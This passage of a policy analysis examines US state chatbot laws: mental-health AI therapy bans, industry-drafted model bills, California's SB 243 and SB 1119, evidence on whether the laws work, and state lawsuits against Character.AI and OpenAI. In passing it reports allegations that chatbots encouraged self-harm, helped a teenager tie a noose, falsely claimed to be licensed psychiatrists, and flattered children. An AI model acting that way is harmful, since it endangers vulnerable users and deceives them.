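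The final law allows therapists to use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve any mental health services. It specifically includes products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, if a professional prescribes or recommends them, and also exempts approved research studies. *Side by Side Summary* (McLinn, 2026), a comparison of the two chambers' bills by the legislature's lawyer, describes a Senate version without the exceptions for research and cleared products, so the committee that reconciled the bills probably added them.

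Technology companies had less success. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), asked Vermont to adopt one of Nevada's two legal definitions of mental health services. CCIA chose the one for therapists, which covers only services "provided by a provider of mental and behavioral health care". That wording would have defeated the purpose of a ban on AI therapy, because a chatbot working alone is not a licensed provider and its services would not have counted as mental health services.

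Vermont did not adopt that definition, but it did narrow another phrase that CCIA had criticized, changing "any advice" on diagnosis or treatment in the social workers' draft to "clinical advice". Wolter had also called the definitions too broad, so CCIA may not have prompted the change.

### Whether later states compared the designs

There is little sign that states compared Utah's approach with that of Illinois and Nevada before passing their own laws. Currier told Vermont's legislators that Illinois and Nevada had passed laws, but didn't mention Utah's or cite any results. Vermont's licensing office offered a slower route that included research on other states, but the legislature banned AI therapy right away. The clearest comparison comes from Kansas, where the licensing board set out Nevada's and Utah's rules side by side, but Kansas has not passed a law on mental health chatbots.

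The prohibition was also easier to adopt. Every state already licenses therapists, so a ban only extends an existing system, whereas Utah's design needs an agency to receive safety policies and someone to judge whether operators followed them. An organized profession also backed the prohibition in several states, while no other state had an office like Utah's four-person one to promote Utah's approach. These reasons would explain the pattern even if Utah's law were working well.

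Few legislators opposed these bills. Nevada's assembly passed AB 406 by 42 votes to 0, and both of Vermont's chambers approved the final version of H.816 by voice vote without opposition, Seven Days reported.

### Unsafe advice and lost care

Supporters of prohibition argued that chatbots give dangerous advice and that no one is accountable for it. Currier cited Adam Raine's death and said ChatGPT had helped him tie a noose. She also described chatbots that say they cannot diagnose a user and then do so anyway. A human therapist must train for a license and can lose it. Maine's sponsor, Representative Amy Kuhn, made a similar point in testimony quoted by the Sun Journal, calling decisions about treatment "core tasks" that depend on a professional's training and judgment.

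The accountability argument is the stronger of the two, because it applies even to a chatbot that usually gives good advice. Utah addresses it by making operators document their safeguards, but doing so gives them a legal defense, which may make it harder for a harmed user to hold anyone responsible.

The case of unsafe advice that Currier used to justify a ban may fall outside it, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. Nevada's ban covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care. Vermont's covers communication "intended to diagnose or treat", and the maker of a general assistant could argue that this doesn't describe its product either. The crisis protocols in companion chatbot laws address unsafe advice more directly.

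Opponents argued that bans could keep people from getting care. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, warned that AB 406 could deny Nevadans a safe and effective new treatment. Currier conceded that the need for mental health care exceeds the supply. She called the evidence for AI therapy hopeful but too weak to meet the standard required of human therapists.

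Someone in Nevada who cannot find a therapist or legally get a therapy app can still describe her depression to a general AI assistant. If many people do that, the ban will have moved them from products designed for mental health care to products that were not. Usage data from Nevada, Illinois and Utah could help show whether this is happening. Vermont's lawmakers have asked for a report on a narrower question, how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI, by January 15, 2027.

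## Model bills from industry and advocacy groups

Vermont's social workers put their name on the draft they gave the legislature. Who wrote several other chatbot bills of 2026 is harder to find out. Legislators in at least seven states took up bills with much of the same structure and wording, and Google supported at least three of those bills. In California, the newest chatbot law grew out of a ballot measure that OpenAI proposed with Common Sense Media, the children's group behind the vetoed AB 1064.

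### One text in several states

In March 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared bills from Arizona (HB 2311), Colorado (HB 1263), Georgia (SB 540), Hawaii (SB 3001), Idaho (SB 1297) and Nebraska (LB 1185). It found that all six resembled Oregon's SB 1546 but were easier on companies. Five of them, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots that are part of another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases allowing only the attorney general to sue, and applied the rules for minors in fewer situations.

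Google had spoken in favor of the Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska bills. Transformer inferred that someone had coordinated the six bills, but as of March it had no proof of who wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions.

The dates make it doubtful that Oregon's bill was the template. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) dates from January 21 and Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026) from February 13, but Oregon's legislature did not pass its bill until March. A drafter could have worked from Oregon's bill before it passed, but the texts differ where Oregon's wording is most distinctive. Oregon defined the product differently in its first draft and in its final law. Oregon's duties toward minors begin when an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, while the Arizona and Hawaii bills required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".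 The same phrase appears in Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose RS33347 / S1297*.

Oregon's law shares a few clauses with these bills, such as a limit on role-play of romance between adults and minors. That idea could have started in Oregon's law, in the bills, or in a third text used for both.

The Idaho and Nebraska bills match in most of their clauses.

| Clause | Idaho SB 1297 | Nebraska LB 1185 |
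|---|---|---|
| Title | Conversational AI Safety Act | Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act |
| Notice to minors with accounts | Constant disclaimer, or repeated notices | Constant disclaimer, or repeated notices |
| Rewards for minors | No points meant to drive engagement | No points or unpredictable rewards meant to drive engagement |
| Sexual content for minors | Measures to prevent it | Measures to prevent it |
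| Parents | Supervision tools | Privacy and account tools |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol |
| Claims to provide mental health care | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Order of the rules | Everyone first, then minors | Minors first, then everyone |
| Effective date | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

The definitions are even closer. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* defines an account holder as someone "who has or opens an account or profile" to use the service. Nebraska's definition begins with the same words, and Arizona's is identical apart from two commas. Iowa's *Senate File 2417*, which was not among Transformer's six, defines the same two terms in the same order but rephrases both, as a state's drafting office might do with a text from elsewhere.

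More of the states share other details. Idaho's published code lets an operator either show minors a constant disclaimer or give them a notice at the start of each session and every three hours. Arizona's bill offered the same choice, as did an early draft of Georgia's. Nebraska's and Arizona's bills also list their bans on chatbot conduct with minors in the same order, from sexual material to role-play of adult-minor romance. Both shield the developer of an AI model from liability when another company runs the chatbot. Georgia's final law contains a stray reference to the developer of a "conversational AI service", which is probably left over from a similar provision.

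The shared text itself borrows from California. The rules in Arizona's bill on sexual images and on telling a user to have sex closely follow California's SB 243, as does its crisis clause, which gives the same examples of a suicide hotline and a crisis text line. The rule against rewards at unpredictable intervals resembles one that California's legislators dropped from SB 243. Arizona's bill also forbids a chatbot to claim to provide "professional mental or behavioral health care", a phrase that appears in both Nebraska's and Nevada's laws. Nebraska therefore more likely took the phrase from a common draft than directly from Nevada.

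### What the exemptions leave out

Arizona's *House Bill 2311* (2026) exempts any chatbot that is "a feature within another software application", provided the larger application is not a conversational AI service. For example, a company might offer the same chatbot in its own app and in the inbox of a photo-sharing app. If a 14-year-old with an account tells the chatbot in its own app that she wants to die, the operator must try to refer her to a crisis service, but the bill requires nothing if she writes the same words in the photo app. The publication *Transformer* named Meta and Google as companies that could benefit from the exemption.

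Another exemption covers assistants on consumer devices. California exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they do not form relationships with users. Arizona's bill had no such condition and also exempted assistants that people type to, so an assistant that comes with a phone might have qualified.

The rules for minors depend on whether the user has an account and on what the operator knows. A child who uses a free chatbot without logging in is not an account holder, even if her age is obvious. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, called this kind of wording a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticized these provisions, but argued that even Hawaii's standard could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users.

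Both objections are reasonable. Companies that must act on weaker signs of a user's age will probably study their users more closely, but if they only have to act when they are nearly certain, they can avoid looking for those signs.

### Google and the Nebraska hearing

At the February 9 hearing on Nebraska's LB 1185, Senator Brad von Gillern asked the bill's sponsor, Eliot Bostar, whether TechNet, a technology trade group, had brought him the bill. Von Gillern had just received a letter from the group. Bostar replied that the bill began with his own interest in the subject, after "some troubling events", and that he then worked with the industry to find suitable rules (Nebraska Legislature, 2026, hearing transcript). He also presented an amendment that came from talks with industry and other stakeholders.

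Google's lobbyist, Tim Hruza, was the first to testify in favor of the bill. He read from a letter that praised it for setting "a consistent responsibility floor across the industry" and noted that Google already referred users in crisis to hotlines. Much of the bill would have required Google's competitors to do what Google said it was already doing. Tech Nebraska, an industry association, and the Greater Omaha Chamber welcomed the lack of a private right of action. A psychologist also spoke in favor, and nobody testified against the bill.

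Tech Nebraska's only request was that the law not treat a shop's support chatbot like a social one. The committee added an exemption for customer service bots, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). It also made enforcement by the attorney general optional, replacing "shall" with "may". All eight members voted to advance the bill. The bill had already been out of committee for a month when Transformer predicted it would die there.

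The same committee considered another chatbot bill, LB 1083. According to the Nebraska Legislature's news service, an official from the attorney general's office testified for the bill and said it would let the state hold companies to their own safety standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, CCIA (2026) called LB 1083 "expansive and fragmented" and compared it unfavorably with LB 1185.

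Senators moved the provisions of LB 1185 into LB 525, a farm data privacy bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). LB 525 passed 49 to 0 on April 10. That vote is a poor measure of support for the chatbot rules, since senators could not vote against them without also voting against the farm privacy rules.

### Steady requests or a common draft

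Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on individual provisions and has been "consistent on what they want to see". If so, similar exemptions would appear in many states through ordinary lobbying, because the same company keeps asking for them.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Hruza mentioned only conversations held after Bostar introduced his bill, and in Hawaii a Google representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing on March 18. But requests for single provisions do not explain why the bills share a title and a definition of "account holder", which no company has much reason to lobby for. Someone must have passed on a fuller text, and it could have been a legislator, because Nebraska's bill was public for three weeks before Idaho's appeared. However, NPR reported later in 2026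 that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country, which makes Google the most likely source.

Giving a legislator a finished draft is legal and common, and Vermont's social workers did it too. The objection to what happened in these states is the lack of disclosure. Vermont's legislators could see whose draft they had and judge it accordingly, but in Nebraska a senator had to guess where a bill came from, and in Idaho the official sponsor was a committee.

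### Arizona's additions and the veto

States that start from a common draft can end up with different laws, and Arizona's senators changed their version a great deal. Under the amendments listed in the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, operators would have to tell every account holder, not only minors, that the chatbot is AI, and prevent statements that encourage suicide. Most of the other additions were about privacy. Operators could not require government identification or a face scan to check ages unless federal law demanded it. They would have to delete any data collected for age checks and certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had done so. One clause would bar anyone from using the act to set up a social credit system.

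These additions have no counterpart in the companion chatbot laws of New York or California. They reflect Arizona legislators' own fear of online identity checks. The senate passed the bill 28 to 0. The house had approved its own version 43 to 13 in February, but accepted the senate's by only 35 to 20.

Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed HB 2311 on June 19, one of 88 vetoes that day (Fischer, 2026). According to the Arizona State Senate's summary of her veto message, she rejected the bill because it kept families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's own ability to bring actions.

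The bill's text supports all three objections. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, which were $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 per operator. The bill also barred people from using a violation to support a lawsuit under any other law. If a chatbot encouraged a child to kill himself, his parents could still have sued on other grounds, but they could not have relied on the operator's breach of this act. The third objection probably refers to a senate clause that would have stopped the attorney general from reaching any settlement that went beyond the act's express requirements.

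Nebraska's law has the same $500,000 ceiling and also leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone. Business groups in Nebraska cited the enforcement rules as a reason to support the bill, while Arizona's governor cited them as a reason to reject the bill there.

The other five bills on Transformer's list became law, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Hawaii ended up stricter than Arizona's on some points.

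### Changing the bill that others copy

A company can also influence many states by changing one bill that other legislatures are likely to copy. California's SB 243 is the best example. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that technology trade groups at first opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064, the stricter bill on children. Several came to accept SB 243 as the alternative after its author, Senator Steve Padilla, agreed to amendments that removed independent audits and exempted video games and smart speakers. Two people familiar with the talks told Lima-Strong that Governor Newsom's office had been consulted on recent amendments.

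In state filings for the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California. CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, reported $40,000. Common Sense Media reported a little over $94,000, so the four industry groups together spent about five times as much. These sums are only a rough measure of the effort, because they cover all the bills each group worked on and exclude the final months of the fight.

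In three months, the American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on over 90 online advertisements about California politics. It used more than two dozen of them to attack AB 1064, with the message that the bill would "hurt classrooms". The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had never seen an organization hire extra lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final votes because of the amendments. The pediatricians warned that the weakened bill could "establish a harmful precedent for other states". Padilla answered that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it.

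The pediatricians were right about the exemptions for video games and speakers, which Washington, Oregon and Connecticut kept. They were too pessimistic about the rest, because those states also wrote stricter rules for minors than California's. The exemptions that trade groups won in one legislature spread to others where no company is known to have drafted the bills, but the groups could not keep later legislators from adding duties.

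After Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media said the governor had been under "tremendous pressure from the tech lobby", according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it might keep minors from using chatbots at all, which was also one of the industry's arguments. That overlap does not show that lobbying persuaded him, because the bill's test was strict enough to raise the concern by itself.

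### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

California lets voters pass laws directly if a measure's backers collect enough signatures. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing such a measure on chatbots and children. Child safety and technology policy groups objected to its text and to how it had come about, and in March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the measure and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the effort on hold.

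Two nearly identical bills took its place: SB 1119, by Padilla, and AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Committee staff in the California Legislature described the bills' origins differently. The Assembly's July analysis of SB 1119 presents both as an attempt to build on the ballot measure, while the Senate's June analysis of AB 2023 presents them as the product of meetings with interested groups after Newsom's veto. Both accounts can be true if the people at those meetings worked from the measure's framework.

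As SB 1119 stood on June 25, a chatbot operator would have to judge a 15-year-old's age mainly by a signal from her phone. Under a separate California law, her parents can enter her age when they set up the phone from 2027, and the phone then sends apps her age bracket. By default, the chatbot would end a conversation after an hour and stop after two hours a day. Within 48 hours, the operator would delete what she wrote unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember it. It would send her no notifications overnight or during school hours. If her account were linked to a parent's and her messages showed a substantial risk of harm, the parent would get an alert within 12 hours.

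The bill also required operators to prevent certain chatbot behavior toward children, including encouraging self-harm, offering diagnoses, claiming to be conscious and giving "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning flattery strong enough to impair a child's judgment. Each operator would have to assess the risks to children and publish a safety policy. Independent auditors would check compliance every year and report to the attorney general, who would keep the reports confidential but could share them with researchers.

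Several of these provisions resemble what OpenAI had already promised. After Adam Raine's parents sued, the company announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off the chatbot's memory and get a notification if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. OpenAI and Google therefore supported bills that were close to their own practice. Such bills give each company an advantage over competitors with less developed safeguards. Their practice is also some evidence that companies can comply with the rules, which legislators had few other ways to check.

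SB 1119 went well beyond existing practice on enforcement, the subject of Children Now's complaint. Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, multiplied by the number of children affected. Children who suffered actual harm could sue for damages, including punitive damages. If a fault caused an operator to miss ten required notices to each of 100 children, and a court treated each missed notice as a negligent violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million, ten times Nebraska's ceiling.

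The main trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody could apply a standard of emotional harm to "a reasonable child" when children differ so much in age and resilience. The American Innovators Network said that audits and yearly risk assessments would be disproportionately expensive for startups. TechNet pointed out that California's legislators had already removed audits from SB 243. It also complained that the bill and SB 243 would set different rules for the same reminders to minors.

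TechNet's most interesting objection was that legislators were replacing SB 243 without knowing whether it worked. The law had been in force for only six months, and operators did not have to report any figures to the state until July 2027, so TechNet argued that there was "no empirical record" of its effects. This is hard to dispute, but it is less convincing as a reason to wait, because the audits and research access that TechNet's side opposed would have produced some of the missing evidence.

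The final law repealed SB 243's duties toward known minors, which removed the conflict between the two sets of reminders. Earlier amendments had excluded universities and employers that provide chatbots only to their own students or staff. Legislators also cut the deadline for alerting parents from 24 hours in the version TechNet criticized to 12 hours in the June version.

Some supporters also wanted California to borrow from New York. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego asked for parts of S 9051, which New York's legislature had recently passed. S 9051 builds on the language of AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed, so wording he had rejected returned to California's legislature through New York's bill. The committee's staff suggested aligning the California and New York bills.

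The July analysis lists Common Sense Media as a supporter. It does not list OpenAI, but OpenAI supported the law that Newsom signed on September 10. The measure's two original backers therefore ended up on the opposite side from most of the industry's trade groups, so the industry has no single position on chatbot laws.

### Drafts from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also write and publish model bills. The best documented is the People-First Chatbot Bill. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* explains its central idea, that chatbots are products and that their makers should be held responsible for the harm they cause, as the maker of a faulty airbag would be. More than 70 organizations have endorsed the bill. EPIC lists them by state, including groups in Georgia, Louisiana, Oregon, Texas and Vermont, so a legislator can see which local groups support the bill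 and might speak for it at a hearing.

Sponsors introduced versions in Arizona and Vermont, but neither state had a companion chatbot law by early December 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Transparency Coalition and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, have their own drafts. There is no reliable count of how many legislators have used them.

On the available figures, chatbot bills that companies supported became law much more often than others. Five of the six on Transformer's list became law, and the sixth reached the governor. Of the roughly 120 other chatbot bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's count, six, or 5 percent, had become law by August.

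The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Transformer made its list in mid-March, when the Arizona, Georgia and Hawaii bills had already passed one chamber. But the other three bills, in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska, had not yet passed a chamber, and they also became law. Corporate support probably helped by removing opposition. In Nebraska, for example, the groups most likely to oppose a chatbot bill testified for it.

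Counting whole bills also misses much of what advocates achieved. AB 1064 failed in California, but legislators in Connecticut and New York drew on it for their own laws.

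## What states learned from enforcement and evidence

Legislators can use lawsuits and news reports from other states to learn what harm chatbots have done, and votes and vetoes there to learn which bills can pass. They can also learn from experience with a law in force whether its rules help anyone. Only this last kind of learning, about results, counts as policy learning, and it takes the longest.

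### Most bills came before any results

The dates make it very unlikely that states learned from the results of each other's companion laws. Governor Newsom approved California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025, according to the California Legislature. New York's law was not yet in force, so California had no results from it to study. Washington's sponsors filed their bill the day before SB 243 took effect. Colorado's bill followed on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning requirements for an operator of a conversational artificial intelligence service*.

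| Event | Date | SB 243's time in force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington sponsors file HB 2225 | December 31, 2025 | Not yet in force |
| California committee hears SB 300 | January 13, 2026 | 12 days |
| Nebraska senator introduces LB 1185 | January 21, 2026 | 20 days |
| Idaho committee introduces SB 1297 | February 13, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Colorado sponsors introduce HB 1263 | February 19, 2026 | 7 weeks |
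| Oregon enacts SB 1546 | March 31, 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Colorado's governor signs HB 1263 | May 29, 2026 | 21 weeks |
| California's governor signs SB 1119 | September 10, 2026 | 36 weeks |
| Annual reports under SB 243 begin | July 1, 2027 | 78 weeks |

New York's law took effect about two months before California's, but it will not produce any reports. California's reports must count the previous calendar year's crisis referrals, according to *New Laws 2026*, a guide to new statutes, so the first ones should cover 2026. Most legislatures will not have these figures at the start of a session until 2028.

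Even then, the figures will not show whether the referrals helped, because they don't include how many people called the hotline. They will also be hard to compare. Suppose one operator reports 5,000 referrals and another with the same number of users reports 500. The second operator may have fewer users in distress, or its software may miss nine cases out of ten.

Weaker evidence was available sooner. In December 2025, anyone in New York could have opened a companion app and checked whether it displayed the required notice. That would have been evidence of whether the app complied, but not of whether the notice changed how people used it.

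The mental health laws had more time to produce results. Illinois's prohibition had been in force for about ten months when Vermont's took effect in June 2026, long enough to count complaints or survey therapists. But Vermont's social workers, who promoted the Illinois model, cited no such results. Utah narrowed its 2024 disclosure law in 2025, about a year after passing it, so that change is a more plausible example of policy learning. Lobbying could also explain the narrower wording, and the text of the amendment does not show why it was changed.

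### An objection twelve days after SB 243 took effect

Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, was already trying to strengthen it in January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for the January 13 hearing, explains the changes he wanted.

SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from producing sexual images for minors. SB 300 would have required preventing such material outright and, by dropping the word "visual", would have covered written material too.

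The bill would have applied the duties toward minors when an operator had "actual knowledge" of a user's age. This standard is less lenient than it sounds because, under California's law on age signals from phones, a developer that receives a signal is legally considered to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 300. They objected to changing the law before anyone had "any opportunity to observe how the original law operates in practice". They also argued there was "no demonstrated need" for the changes and no clear gap to fill. TechNet made a similar argument against SB 1119 that summer.

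The coalition was right that nobody had any results yet. Its claim that there was no gap is less convincing, because a rule on visual material leaves out written role-play, which is clear without a year of data. Evidence would have been more useful for judging the change from requiring reasonable measures to requiring outright prevention, since a few months of records could have shown how often reasonable measures failed.

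Padilla argued for acting anyway, saying that AI was changing quickly and children needed the strongest safeguards available. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that chatbots' immersive design made it hard for users to judge what they were told. Committee staff cited a report that Meta's internal policy had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also noted that Elon Musk's company xAI offered sexually explicit companions and that OpenAI planned to allow erotica.

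These sources gave the committee a good deal of evidence about harm and new products, but none about how its own law, SB 243, was working. Seven of the analysis's eight footnotes cite material published before Newsom signed the bill. The eighth cites a news story about OpenAI's erotica plan, published two days after he signed. Staff last checked their online sources on December 16, 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect.

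### Evidence of harm is not evidence that a rule works

Much of the research on companion chatbots measures how people use them. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to look more closely at the apps themselves.

Rauh and colleagues chose five popular companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from a list of more than 130. One researcher followed a script on each app that covered signing up, using it for free, and buying and canceling a subscription. The researcher also returned after breaks of 4 and 25 hours and recorded any notifications the app had sent. For most of the test, two people separately marked each app's dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

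The researchers found 87 dark patterns in a single category, misleading or hidden information, and disagreed about only four. All five apps used designs meant to increase spending and engagement. This supports the view behind Washington's and Oregon's rules on manipulative design, that such designs are common in companion apps, but it does not show whether a legal rule would reduce them. The researchers found the apps through the Irish and British app stores, so the study did not test compliance with American laws.

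A state could adapt the method cheaply. An investigator could chat from one account for more than three hours, register a second as a 15-year-old's, and mention self-harm from a third, recording how the chatbot responds each time. The state would then learn within days, instead of years, whether operators follow the rules.

Finding out whether the rules help users is harder. Supporters of SB 300 cited a study by MIT and OpenAI that linked heavy ChatGPT use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less socializing. But the link may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. Even if heavy use causes loneliness, the study does not show that a reminder every three hours prevents it.

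An experiment that randomly assigned users to see a reminder, or a particular type of crisis referral, could answer such questions. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each of two groups:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each group with the outcome being studied. With $n$ users in each group, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

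Suppose 10 percent of users who see the standard referral contact a crisis line, and better wording would raise that to 12 percent. An experiment would need about 3,800 users in each group to detect that increase, a number a large operator could easily reach. Now suppose 14 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, and a rule would reduce that by a fifth. Detecting the reduction within a year would take about 2.5 million users in each group. States that want to know whether their laws work will therefore have to rely mostly on intermediate measures, such as calls to crisis lines.

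Researchers could also compare states with and without a law, since the laws take effect at different times. However, operators may apply the same rules to users in every state. OpenAI, for example, gives ChatGPT users break reminders during long sessions. If people in a state without a reminder law see the reminders anyway, comparing that state with New York will make New York's law seem useless even if the reminders work.

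Reminders could also do harm. A person who talks to a chatbot because nobody else will listen may feel lonelier after being reminded every hour that it isn't human. A notice that appears while someone is talking about suicide might end the conversation at a dangerous moment. These risks are only plausible, but they are a reason to test reminders before making them more frequent. Four states have already made them more frequent for minors.

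OpenAI puts teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at less than 15 minutes a day, so most of them would probably never see a three-hour reminder.

Evidence on age checks matters more now that the laws depend on them. SB 1119 requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). How well age checks work depends on how many children pass as adults and how many adults are mistaken for children. The SB 300 hearing records have no figures for either error. They also contain no tests of reminders or referrals, and neither do the findings in Washington's law or the social workers' testimony in Vermont.

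### Attorneys general relied on older laws

States went to court without waiting for their chatbot laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (July 2026) described attorneys general as using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI companies, and the most prominent cases fit that description.

| Action | Date | Main legal basis | Companion law in the state |
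|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky against Character.AI | January 8, 2026 | Data privacy, consumer protection and data breach laws | None |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | By July 2026 | Rules on the unlicensed practice of medicine | None |
| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | Probably consumer protection law | None |
| Eight states against OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | Consumer protection laws, plus privacy and injury claims in some states | Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, from 2027 |
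| 40 attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy | October 14, 2026 | Consumer protection and privacy laws | In force in New York, California and Hawaii |

Kentucky was the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes, he sued eight days after the state's new data privacy act took effect and based part of the case on it. The complaint alleges that Character.AI did not get verifiable consent from parents of children under 13, and that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

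Kentucky's general privacy law covered chatbots without mentioning them in its title, and the attorney general could use it right away. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) said Kentucky's lawsuit might be the start of a wave of enforcement.

Pennsylvania's Department of State used a different legal theory, accusing Character.AI of practicing medicine without a license. The complaint describes chatbot characters that claimed to be psychiatrists licensed in Pennsylvania, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The company argues, among other defenses, that users who have been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what the chatbot said, according to the law firm Dechert.

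That defense shows that a notice meant to protect users may also help the operator in court. New York's S 7263A, which the state senate passed in May 2026, would stop operators from using a notice that the chatbot is not human to escape liability for the harms the bill covers. The clause addresses a legal problem that legislators could foresee without data on how users react to notices.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. In September the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. These demands go further than any of the twelve companion laws. Zweifel-Keegan calls the suit similar to those that eight other states filed in October, and this comparison is the best available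 indication of the suit's legal basis.

### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already had protections for children and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

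The suits share the central claim that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while cutting short its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan lists their differences. Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana uses its consumer privacy law, which forbids features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service without consent. Iowa stresses harm to older residents, which can lead to higher penalties.

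The states coordinated their eight suits and drew on the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts, so the suits are not independent judgments about OpenAI. Filing separately lets each state try its case before a local jury and gives the states eight chances to win.

Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws, but none was in force yet, so their attorneys general had to use older laws or wait until 2027. They might have used the older laws even if the new ones had been in force, because the older laws cover much of the same conduct. Arizona's complaint, for example, includes claims about designs that make users dependent, missing age checks, and unlicensed medical and legal advice, all common subjects of chatbot bills.

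A chatbot law mainly adds a clearer duty. Until Iowa's law takes effect, if ChatGPT does not tell a user there that it is an AI, the attorney general must convince a court that the omission was unfair or deceptive. Afterward, the omission can itself be a violation, which will be easier to prove. But winning such a case may do less for children than winning the broader claims in the current suit.

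Arizona Governor Hobbs vetoed HB 2311 partly because it restricted the state's ability to bring legal action. Less than four months later, the state sued under its general consumer protection law. The suit shows that the state intended to use the power she wanted to preserve, though it does not prove that the veto was right.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, which gave the states a new way to press their demands. A buyer could acquire the company's models and its users' chats without being bound by the company's promises. On October 14, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, filed a notice asking for protections in any sale.

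The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains why states sought these protections. State investigators had found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its service, but a new owner could lift those restrictions. That risk is one of the better arguments for a statute, because a legal duty would still apply after a change of owner.

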